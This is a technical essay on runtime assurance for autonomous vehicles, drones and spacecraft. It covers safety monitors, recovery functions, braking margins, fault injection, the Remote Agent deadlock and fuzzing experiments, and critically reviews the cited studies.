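ASTM International's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), is the industry standard for this architecture. It defines four parts around the complex function.

| Part | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check incoming data for validity and consistency, and pass only assured data to the other parts |
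| Safety monitor | Continuously evaluate the aircraft, the complex function or both, and select which function controls the output |
| Switch | Pass on the output of the selected function and no other |
| Recovery function | Generate outputs intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state, if necessary with reduced service |

All four must reach the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment, but the complex function does not have to. In practice, this shifts the burden of certification to the monitor. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues conclude in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that developers can lower the level of the complex function but must build the monitor to the highest level required of the function as a whole, which is level A if a failure would be catastrophic.

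The standard distinguishes two limits. The outer limit is a predefined bound, and if the aircraft breaches it, the runtime assurance system has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, which designers derive from the bound so that the monitor acts before the aircraft reaches the bound. The standard considers the aircraft protected only in conditions where both a monitor and a recovery function work. For example, a monitor that detects icing doesn't protect the aircraft unless a recovery function can fly it with ice on the wings.

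Runtime assurance appeals to developers partly because they could upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. The proof doesn't involve the complex function, so retraining a neural network doesn't invalidate the proof.

### Drawing the boundary

Let x be the vehicle's state (its position, speed and so on) and let A be the set of states that break no safety rule. Let φ(t; x) be the state the vehicle reaches if the recovery function takes over at x and runs for time t. The recoverable set is

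R = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}.

R is only part of the set of allowed states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, so its state is allowed, but that state is outside R because no controller can prevent the crash.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of R has a simple formula. If the obstacle is at distance d, the speed is v and the brakes can always deliver a deceleration of b, the car needs v²/(2b) to stop. The margin is

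h = d − v²/(2b),

and the car can recover as long as h is not negative. The proof is short. During braking, the distance d shrinks at v metres per second. The speed falls at b, so the braking distance v²/(2b) also shrinks at v metres per second. The margin therefore stays constant, and a car that begins braking with h ≥ 0 stops short of the obstacle or just at it.

The basic switching rule is to use the recovery function when h < ε and the complex function otherwise, where ε is a small positive allowance. The allowance has to be generous enough for real equipment, because sensing the obstacle, running the check and applying the brakes all take time. Let τ be the longest possible total delay, including the wait until the monitor's next check. The complex function controls the car throughout τ, so the calculation has to assume the worst it could do, which is to accelerate at its maximum rate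 a. The distance needed is then

D(v) = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b),

and the monitor must brake whenever d < D(v). The table uses a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², with braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Dry road, no delay | Dry road, with delay | Wet road, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 15.3 m | 20.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 47.0 m | 65.4 m |
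| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 95.3 m | 135.4 m |

With the car travelling at 20 m/s, a monitor designed without accounting for the delay would trigger 33.3 metres from the obstacle. In the worst case, the car would then hit the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s, or 46 km/h, even with every component working as designed.

The table also shows the sensor range required. If the sensors reliably detect obstacles only within 60 metres, the monitor can guarantee a stop from 20 m/s on a dry road, but on a wet road it would have to limit the car to about 19 m/s. It would also need data indicating that the road is wet. The proof assumes that the car can brake with deceleration b, so it does not apply on ice, where the car cannot brake that hard.

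Most vehicles have too many variables for a formula like this. Designers can still compute a recoverable set in advance, but the methods work poorly on complicated systems and often give a region much smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary. Auto GCAS instead simulates the recovery manoeuvre on board from the current state and checks whether the aircraft would stay safe.

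A simulation can only run for a finite time, but the definition of R requires safety for ever, so designers require the simulated path to end in a state that the vehicle can hold indefinitely. A car could stop in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft could circle clear of obstacles until its fuel runs low, and a spacecraft could enter an orbit that stays a safe distance from other objects. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. It also checks the path only at sampled moments, so it does not strictly rule out a violation between them.

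### What has to be proved

The monitor must detect the danger while the vehicle is still inside R, and the braking example shows how much that depends on delays. But triggering too early annoys pilots. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable waiting. The designers then decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still prevent a crash. This leaves a window of 1.5 seconds in which to start the recovery. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off.

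The recovery function must also work from every state in which the monitor could hand over, including high speeds and steep banks. Designers have to block the handover where the recovery manoeuvre would be unsafe, so Auto GCAS does not activate during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. To show that recovery will work, engineers can verify the recovery function thoroughly beforehand, as in the ASTM standard. Alternatively, they can leave it unverified and have the vehicle simulate its recovery continuously, storing the latest trajectory that ended safely. If the next simulation fails, the vehicle follows the stored trajectory. With this second approach, engineers have to verify the simulation and its vehicle model instead.

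The monitor and recovery function must not share the complex function's faults. If the monitor relies on the same sensor as the complex function and that sensor fails, the monitor will not detect the resulting danger. The recovery itself could also be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fault in the F-16's inertial navigation must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. It therefore does not activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

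That rule is sensible with a pilot on board, but on a pilotless aircraft nothing would prevent a collision if the complex function went wrong while the monitor was disabled. The designers would need to estimate how often this happens, which again requires fault trees and analysis of latent faults and common causes.

The quality of the complex function still matters when the monitor is good, because the more often the function needs rescuing, the more reliable the monitor and recovery function must be. Suppose the complex function needs rescuing once in 100 flight hours. To keep failed rescues to one in a billion hours, the monitor and recovery function could fail at most once in ten million attempts. If rescues were needed only once in 10,000 hours, one failure in 100,000 attempts would be good enough. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98%. That makes it an excellent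 backup for pilots, who rarely lose consciousness, but 98% would be far too low for a function that misbehaved every week. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard advised treating repeated recoveries within one mission as a sign that the complex function was not working properly.

### Only some requirements can be enforced

Rushby reports, from his own earlier work and that of others, that monitoring can guarantee only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as the car touching an obstacle. Any violation happens at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. A monitor can never establish that a liveness property has been violated, because however long the car has been stationary, it might still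 set off.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. The one judged healthier was issuing correct commands, but one of its faults prevented it from putting them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems did not take over because the computers reported that at least one of them had not failed. The emergency resulted from fuel transfers that never happened rather than from a harmful action at any particular moment.

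Rushby's remedy is to add a deadline. "The pumps eventually run" is a liveness property, but "the pumps run at least once an hour" is a safety property, because a monitor can raise an alarm if an hour passes without the pumps running. Most critical systems control something in real time, so engineers can usually find a deadline. They have to choose one that leaves enough time to recover. In this case, the engines must still have enough fuel to keep running while another system takes over the pumps.

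Rushby also argues that monitors should check requirements for the whole system. Certified software rarely violates the detailed requirements for its individual units, and the A340's computers would have passed a check against their unit requirements because those requirements were wrong. Checking a limit on how unevenly fuel may be distributed between tanks would have been more useful.

A complete set of safety properties may not be enough to make a vehicle useful, because a car that stays parked in its garage satisfies all of them.

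### Certifying some of it during operation

Rushby's wider proposal concerns aircraft software that adapts to events nobody planned for, such as losing part of a wing. It works out a new way to fly after the damage occurs, so certifiers cannot examine the result beforehand. Rushby argues that if the software makes some of its design decisions in flight, some of the checking should happen then too, which he calls runtime certification.

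The least ambitious version starts with a safety case written as a theorem that the system meets its requirements under stated assumptions. During flight, monitors check whether those assumptions still hold, and therefore whether the system is still within the bounds of its certificate. A violated assumption doesn't always mean imminent danger, because the requirement may not depend on it at that moment. The response can therefore range from a log entry to a full recovery.

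Some assumptions are hard to check. The Boeing 777 sensor unit that restarted with two faulty accelerometers, for instance, had no dependable way to count how many had failed. For cases like this, Rushby suggests a second kind of monitor, which compares the software's behaviour with a record of how it behaved in testing. The record has to come from tests because a model derived from the program's own code would include the design mistake and treat its effects as normal. An alarm may mean only that the aircraft is in a harmless situation that nobody tested, so this kind of monitor is better suited to giving early warning than to taking control.

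In the more ambitious version, the onboard software derives its own recovery plan from a model of the aircraft, using methods related to mathematical proof. Rushby recommends searching for a diagnosis and a response together, so that the diagnosis goes only as far as needed to choose a response. His example of the jet engine with only four possible responses comes from Faultfinder, a NASA diagnostic system. In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (2008), he says the certifier's new role is to examine the models and trust the synthesis, which is the automatic step from model to plan.

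This approach depends heavily on its models, because a correctly derived plan can still be wrong if the model does not represent the aircraft's damage. An in-flight check can show that a plan satisfies the model's safety properties, but the certifier still has to decide beforehand whether the model is good enough and what the aircraft should do if no plan passes.

Torens and colleagues give a small working example of an automatically generated monitor. Airliners broadcast their positions by radio, and an air taxi could use those broadcasts to avoid them. A broadcast can be wrong or fake, so the monitor compares it with a reading from an onboard sensor. Among other tests, the two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude, and the monitor must repeat the comparison every ten seconds. Engineers write these rules in RTLola, a specification language, and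 a compiler turns them into program code. Before the monitor runs, the tool works out how much memory it will need and the order of its calculations. The tool also annotates the code so that a reviewer can trace each part to a rule.

If a broadcast fails the comparison, the monitor withholds some of the warnings or manoeuvres that depend on it. The design has no separate recovery function. A missing warning is tolerable when the system assists a pilot in good visibility, but the design would not suit a system that had to avoid the other aircraft by itself.

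The example also shows that mistakes can survive in the specification. One rule requires that, beyond 14 nautical miles, the error in the other aircraft's bearing not exceed 0.8 degrees. The printed specification reverses the comparison, so the alarm would sound when the error was acceptable and stay silent when it was too large. This is probably a slip in an illustrative example, but a perfect compiler would reproduce it, and only a person or a test comparing the specification with the original rule would find it.

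### The trouble with monitoring a driverless car

The braking example assumed that the distance to the obstacle was known, but on a real road, finding that distance is the difficult part. Jackson and colleagues argue that this undermines the classic Simplex architecture, because the simple controller that handles recovery usually relies on the same perception software as the complex one. If a neural network in that software fails to detect a pedestrian, the simple controller will not brake either.

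Jackson and colleagues say they initially liked the idea of giving the monitor its own, simpler perception, but concluded that it would not work. They want a monitor that is verifiable (simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively), tolerant (intervening only when there is real danger), and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of normal conditions). They argue that a monitor can have any two of these properties but not all three, because being both tolerant and sensitive requires sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify.

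A monitor simple enough to verify may be unable to distinguish snow from an obstacle. Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect some of them. A simple monitor might brake when more than 10% of the reflections come from close range, but it would then miss a motorcycle that filled less than 10% of the view. With a lower threshold, it would brake for snow on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve the problem but make the monitor much harder to verify.

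Automatic emergency braking can be simple because it sometimes brakes too late to avoid a collision, so it is useful but not sensitive in this sense. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it is unlikely to be verifiable because it relies on the car's full perception system.

The argument is persuasive for a monitor that must work alone in ordinary traffic, but it is not a proof. It depends on how wide a range of conditions "sensitive" covers. In a narrower operational design domain, such as a fenced road with no snow, simple perception might be enough.

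### Making the complex function supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose dividing the work differently between the complex function and the monitor, in a design they call certified control. It uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. To justify each proposed action, the complex function must send the monitor a certificate containing the action, a selection of sensor readings, and sometimes an interpretation of them. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the complex function can select which readings to include but cannot fabricate or alter any. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

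For driving straight ahead, the complex function first removes the lidar points that it considers snow. The monitor then checks the remaining points in three ways:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead.
- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed size.

A laser pulse that returns from 50 metres away must have had a clear path for 50 metres. If such paths fill the lane with no large gaps, any nearby obstacle must be small enough to fit between them. The monitor can check for gaps without recognizing snow. If the complex function wrongly removes the points on a fallen branch, it leaves a gap, and the certificate fails.

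Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks correctly. They used an automated solver to confirm, for arrays of up to 100 points, that no obstacle larger than the permitted gaps can be present if the checks pass. They also built the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. When the road was clear, the monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti. When they made the controller discard the points on a cable, the monitor rejected the certificate.

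The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, all but 98 of which belong to two general-purpose libraries. Counting the libraries is fair because a mistake in either could corrupt the controller's result, and the monitor uses neither. But the experiment involved only basic snow filtering and no machine learning, so it is weak evidence of how large the monitor would be for a real car's perception system.

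The guarantee also does not rule out every obstacle, because a tall, thin pole could fit between the lidar points. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The guarantee also depends on the lidar, the brakes and the low-level controls working. If a bug prevents the complex function from producing a valid certificate, the car will stop even on a clear road. Jackson and colleagues regard stopping as reasonable when the software has failed, but admit that intervening is more of a problem when the intervention is itself risky. Interventions in an aircraft's flight are nearly always risky.

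### Letting the monitor use machine learning

A separate line of work aims to make monitors less cautious while keeping their perception simple. It starts from Perception Simplex, a design in which a classical lidar algorithm checks for obstacles alongside the car's neural networks. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and settings (b here is unrelated to braking). Small obstacles are therefore detectable only at close range, which limits the speed from which the car can always stop in time. However, the only recovery is a full stop, and the monitor treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path, so it may brake for a vehicle parked beside the lane.

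*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds communication in both directions. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the complex function the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests another proposal. It brakes only if the new proposal also fails. This adds no new way for an unsafe action to get through, because the monitor checks every proposal by the same rules. The allowance for delay has to cover the extra time this takes.

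Letting a verified layer use unverified information is more controversial, because safety standards normally forbid it. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

They justify this with a model of how faults spread between functions. The monitor may use a learned function's output if that function neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. Under this condition, a fault in the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision. Using the output of a function that feeds into obstacle detection would break the guarantee, because a single fault in that function could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

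If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is riskier than the old. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to a bad driving decision, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The probability of a bad decision when both faults are present is shown below, using the illustrative values f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

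| Design | Probability of a bad decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.7 |

Bansal and colleagues reply that their guarantee never covered a double fault, and that a car with faulty lane detection is in trouble anyway. They compare assuming that lane detection works to assuming that the brakes work. This comparison makes neural networks look too reliable. Brakes have a long record and a measured failure rate, and glare that hides an obstacle can also hide the lane markings. The paper's definition of independence rules out one function feeding the other, but not a common cause affecting both. The dangerous case is a monitor that detects an obstacle correctly but places it in the wrong lane.

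The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or vehicles moving away from the car, so it does not cover crossing traffic. Bansal and colleagues had to test the two directions of communication in separate simulators because the driving network they chose can share its lane estimates but cannot accept constraints.

### A safe vehicle on a hopeless route

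A vehicle can obey every collision rule and still fail at its task, for instance by skipping a required stop or taking a route too long for its fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor to cover such failures. They define a mission as a set of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted zones and a fuel budget. Like Rushby's deadline, the fuel budget turns "eventually reaches the goal" into a condition that a monitor can check before it is too late.

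Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the vehicle would come too close to a collision, leave the road, enter a restricted zone or no longer be able to finish within budget. A fallback then keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands into a driving simulator and compared six set-ups over 108 runs each, including these four:

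| Monitor | Missions completed | Infeasible missions detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 15% |

Detection alone achieves little. The monitor in the third row detected many of the missions that would fail, but usually too late to save them. Predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%, but predicting eight steps ahead raised it only to 73%. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. These false-rejection figures are rough, because the success rates in those runs are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few runs for each setting.

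Tsai and Hariri examined 30 unsuccessful runs with their monitor. In all 30, the fallback activated but was not enough. In 24 of them, the vehicle also broke its basic safety limits, most often in dense traffic. They conclude that the weakness is mainly in recovery rather than detection.

The monitor simulates what would happen if the vehicle followed the proposed command. Auto GCAS decides when to act by simulating what would happen if the fallback took over, but this monitor doesn't do that. It can therefore correctly reject a command when the fallback, slowing down in lane, no longer works either. A monitor that kept the vehicle in states from which the fallback could recover would have to intervene earlier, and in dense traffic there may be very few such states.

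## Experiments: injected faults, simulation and test flights

Tsai and Hariri deliberately sent faulty commands to a simulated car and discovered how weak their fallback was. This technique, called fault injection, is the most direct way to measure coverage (the share of faults from which a system recovers), because real faults are usually too rare to wait for.

### How fault injection works

Engineers choose a set of faults, such as a sensor stuck at zero or a message that arrives late, and produce each fault or its symptoms while the system is running. They record whether the system detected the fault, how long that took, and whether the vehicle as a whole recovered. They also need runs without faults, because a detector that always reports a fault would have a perfect detection rate.

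A simulator can simulate thousands of faults, including ones that would destroy a real vehicle, but it shows only the effects that its model includes. Testing hardware on a bench adds real noise and timing. Test flights are the most realistic and the most expensive, so they usually include only a handful of faults, and the team needs a way to abandon the test.

The measured coverage depends on which faults the engineers choose and how often they inject each one. If fault i makes up a share pᵢ of the faults that occur in service, and the system recovers from it with probability cᵢ, the real coverage is

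C = Σ pᵢcᵢ.

Suppose a team injects 100 different faults equally often, and the system always recovers from 95 of them and never from the other five. The measured coverage is 95%, but the real coverage is 70% if those five account for 30% of the faults in service, and 99.9% if they account for 0.1%.

The main limit of the method is that the sum also includes faults nobody injected, and the experiment gives no value of cᵢ for those. Somebody had to think of each fault before injecting it, so the result describes recovery only from the faults that people thought to inject.

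Very high coverage is also hard to demonstrate for the listed faults. The air taxi with two computers needed coverage of 99.995%, or one failed recovery in 20,000 faults. A system with exactly that coverage would have a 37% chance of passing 20,000 random injections without a failure, and many worse systems could pass too. The test would need about 60,000 injections to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

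In May 1999 NASA let an experimental program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to test new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how controllers sent the program goals instead of timed commands. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule, its executive carried it out, and a component called Livingstone diagnosed faults.

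Livingstone had a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. It used this model to look for a combination of component states consistent with the commands sent and the readings returned. For example, if a switch reports "off" after a command to turn on, either the switch or its sensor could be faulty. If the device behind the switch is drawing power, only a faulty sensor explains the readings. Livingstone then used the same model to find a repair or a workaround.

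The team simulated some faults that Remote Agent could handle within its current plan and others that required a new plan. In his account of the flight, McHale reports that Remote Agent correctly distinguished failed equipment from failed sensors. When the team simulated a thruster stuck off, Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

The program handled these simulated faults, but a mistake in its own design stopped it. Less than a day after it took control, it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that two tasks in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy, but the executive could not free itself.

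Engineers on the ground interrupted the experiment, which had met 70% of its objectives, and found the cause by the end of that day. A six-hour run on the Friday covered the remaining objectives. The engineers wrote a correction, but the mission team chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced complete success, which is accurate for the planned objectives, but these did not include recovery from a deadlock in the executive.

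The team had found between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months of testing, mostly on fast, simplified testbeds. The deadlock did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight system testbed, because it depended on an unlikely coincidence of timing.

Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake two years earlier. In 1997 they analysed part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker, which is a program that explores every order in which concurrent tasks can take their steps. They found five errors. One was in the background task that starts automatic recovery, which could miss a fault as follows:

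1. The task wakes, compares the spacecraft's state with what the running activities require, and finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime, finds that nothing has, and decides to go back to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a fault occurs and the system sends a wake-up signal.
4. The task has already made its decision, so it goes to sleep and misses the fault.

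The fix is to prevent any interruption between the check in step 2 and going to sleep. The error that stopped Remote Agent in flight had the same structure but was in another part of the code.

SPIN took at most 20 seconds to check a model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, because the group had to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to 500 and limit the number of tasks. The analysis covered every possible timing, but only in this simplified version of part of the program. The group acknowledges that the simplification may have hidden other errors.

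After the flight, a separate team tried to find the deadlock without help from the engineers who had fixed it. The team read the code to pick out a suspicious section, wrote a model of it in Java, and reproduced the error with a tool called Java PathFinder. This is good evidence that the method can find such errors, though the team already knew there was one to find. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, again with simulated faults.

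### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether a backup program written by different people would protect against design mistakes like this one. Students at two American universities independently wrote versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

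Six versions made no mistakes, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused two or more to fail.

The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying each other, and some had made equivalent errors in their logic. The experiment used students and one small program, so the factor of ten does not carry over to an aircraft. But it shows that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities. A recovery function written by another team needs some further reason to be considered independent, such as a much simpler task or different sensors.

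### Detectors that learn

A learned detector learns what normal behaviour looks like from training data. Its developers do not have to write a rule for every fault, so it could in principle detect faults they did not list. Recent experiments provide little evidence of how often it does.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) studies a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. A neural network estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. The system then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these corners, given the runway's known dimensions.

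The monitor works backwards from that answer. It calculates where the corners should appear and compares those points with the network's marks. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect a faulty satellite signal. In simplified form, the test statistic is

s = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the disagreement in coordinate i and σᵢ is the network's standard deviation for it. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six, which leaves two to reveal a mistake. If the network's errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, the chance that s exceeds a threshold T on a good image is e^(−T/2).

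A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per thousand images. At 30 images a second, that is one every 33 seconds if the errors in successive images are independent. Raising the threshold to 27.6 reduces the rate to about one every nine hours, but the monitor then reacts only to larger mistakes.

On 1,261 test images, s behaved much as the theory predicts. Valentin and colleagues then recalculated it as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The two sets of values were clearly separated. This is encouraging, but it involves one large artificial mistake, and the paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. (Its printed pseudocode also has the final comparison the wrong way round, and would reject good images. The results plot s itself, so the slip does not affect them.)

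The monitor cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another, as the paper acknowledges. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the four points would fit a real position perfectly, and s would stay small while the aircraft lined up with the wrong runway.

In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues trained networks to predict telemetry from the Curiosity rover and an Earth satellite. The system raised an alarm when measurements strayed too far from the predictions. It found 84 of the 105 anomalies that specialists had identified in past data, and 12 of its 96 alarms were false. Such a tool might help human controllers, but a spacecraft that relied on it alone would miss one anomaly in five. The anomalies came from incident reports, so the test leaves out any that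 the specialists overlooked.

### A poster and a pedestrian

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One monitor compares the objects that different perception models report inside a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering and braking distance. If the models disagree, a voting mechanism is meant to exclude the model that differs from the rest. The other monitor uses a neural network to look for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to simpler perception software that uses no machine learning.

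To test the first monitor, Aslam and colleagues stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, and the lidar model did not recognize a vehicle. The monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models, the monitor could not resolve the disagreement by majority vote. The test therefore shows that the car can stop when its models disagree, but not that it can identify the faulty model and drive on.

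In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar, the car stopped, and the system saved the recording. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model on that recording, the model recognized the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car. Avoiding that person now depends on the ordinary driving software. The paper does not show how well the retrained model recognizes a person in a different posture, or whether retraining made it worse at anything else.

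Aslam and colleagues describe both tests as qualitative, so there are no rates to compare. They tested each monitor separately, and the results are evidence that fault detection can work on a real car. They did not test the switch to the simpler perception software, so the proposed recovery remains largely untested. The design also hands responsibility to a remote human operator when the car cannot resolve a problem.

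### Scripted and learned recovery

A scripted recovery follows steps engineers chose beforehand, while a learned one adjusts its response to data it collects after the fault, which should help when the damage does not match any script. NASA compared flying with and without learned adaptation on a modified F-15, with a pilot on board.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe a trial in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (2007). Software froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces to imitate a jam. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, both with and without a neural network adjusting the controls. The network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses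 reinforce each other.

The mixed result shows that adaptation can improve control about one axis while creating a new hazard about another. The result also depended on how the pilot and the network reacted to each other, so it provides little evidence about aircraft without a pilot. The test compared the network with no adaptation, so it does not show how the network would have compared with a scripted response designed for a jammed tail.

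A lander on an icy moon such as Europa might have limited battery life and about 40 hours of contact with Earth in every 85, so waiting in safe mode could use up much of the mission. In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative on a full-size robot arm for such a lander at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Their fault detector, MONSID, uses a model of the equipment, as Livingstone does, and does not learn. It calculates each quantity in several ways, for instance from the joint sensors and from a camera's view of the arm, and looks for persistent disagreements. It can distinguish a faulty joint sensor from a faulty motor, but the arm has too few sensors for it to distinguish a faulty motor from a faulty command to that motor.

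The team shifted the last joint by 30 degrees without changing its sensor reading. MONSID detected the mismatch and the controller halted the arm. The learned part then took over, moving the arm through a series of positions and measuring the error at each with a camera. It used the results so far to choose the most informative position to try next. After 38 positions it estimated the shift at 32.7 degrees. The arm corrected for that and delivered its sample. Recalibration took 31 minutes of a 39-minute mission.

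Over about ten trials, the correction's accuracy ranged from 90% to 98%. For a 30-degree fault, 90% would leave an error of three degrees, which may be fine for scooping soil but not for more delicate work. The recovery also had some human help, because someone manually issued a command during the test to make the misalignment visible. The injected faults were all false joint readings, which recalibration is designed to correct, and a seized joint or a broken camera would have been a much harder test.

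Learned recalibration did more than safe mode would have, since the arm finished its job. But a script could also have moved the arm through a fixed series of positions and calculated a correction. Touma and colleagues argue that choosing positions during the process works better when the arm's errors are unknown, but they report no scripted run for comparison.

### Searching for failures nobody listed

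Engineers can also use fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system large numbers of randomly varied inputs and monitors it for bad behaviour. They no longer have to specify each failure to test, but they still decide what to vary and what counts as bad.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues fuzzed their own search-and-rescue drone in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026). The drone has two layers of software, a mission program and an autopilot, and a person can take over by remote control. Each layer has its own modes, and problems can occur when one changes mode at a moment the other is not designed to handle. Their tool, SaFUZZ, flies a simulated mission, waits for a chosen combination of modes, and injects a command after a random delay. A decision tree then classifies the outcome as a pass, a failure or an invalid test.

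| What the tests varied | Tests | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover in different stages of flight | 3,600 | 10 |
| Emergency responses while flying or hovering | 6,480 | 56 |
| Breaches of a virtual boundary, with human commands | 1,080 | 11 |

The tests took 248 hours. SaFUZZ grouped similar failed runs, ran more tests similar to examples from each group, and found the smallest combination of conditions that produced each failure. It presented the results as fault trees whose causes came from the tests rather than from engineers' suspicions.

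This produced 11 distinct failures. Three were mistakes in the decision tree, and the drone's lead software architect helped confirm the other eight as genuine. In one, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. If the command came within a second, it failed in all 20 runs. Between one and five seconds, it failed in 65% of runs, and after five seconds it always worked. The early commands failed because the autopilot accepted the command only after changing to another mode, which the developers had not known.

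Those developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months of simulation and real flights. This is good evidence that fuzzing finds failures that ordinary testing misses, but it comes from one drone, whose builders also built the tool.

Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the failures on a real drone. Four occurred as predicted, and in one of them the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two did not occur, probably because the simulator handled virtual boundaries unrealistically. So at least two of the eight "genuine" failures may be caused by the simulator rather than the drone. Errors like this could also hide failures that the real drone has, however much fuzzing is done in the simulator.

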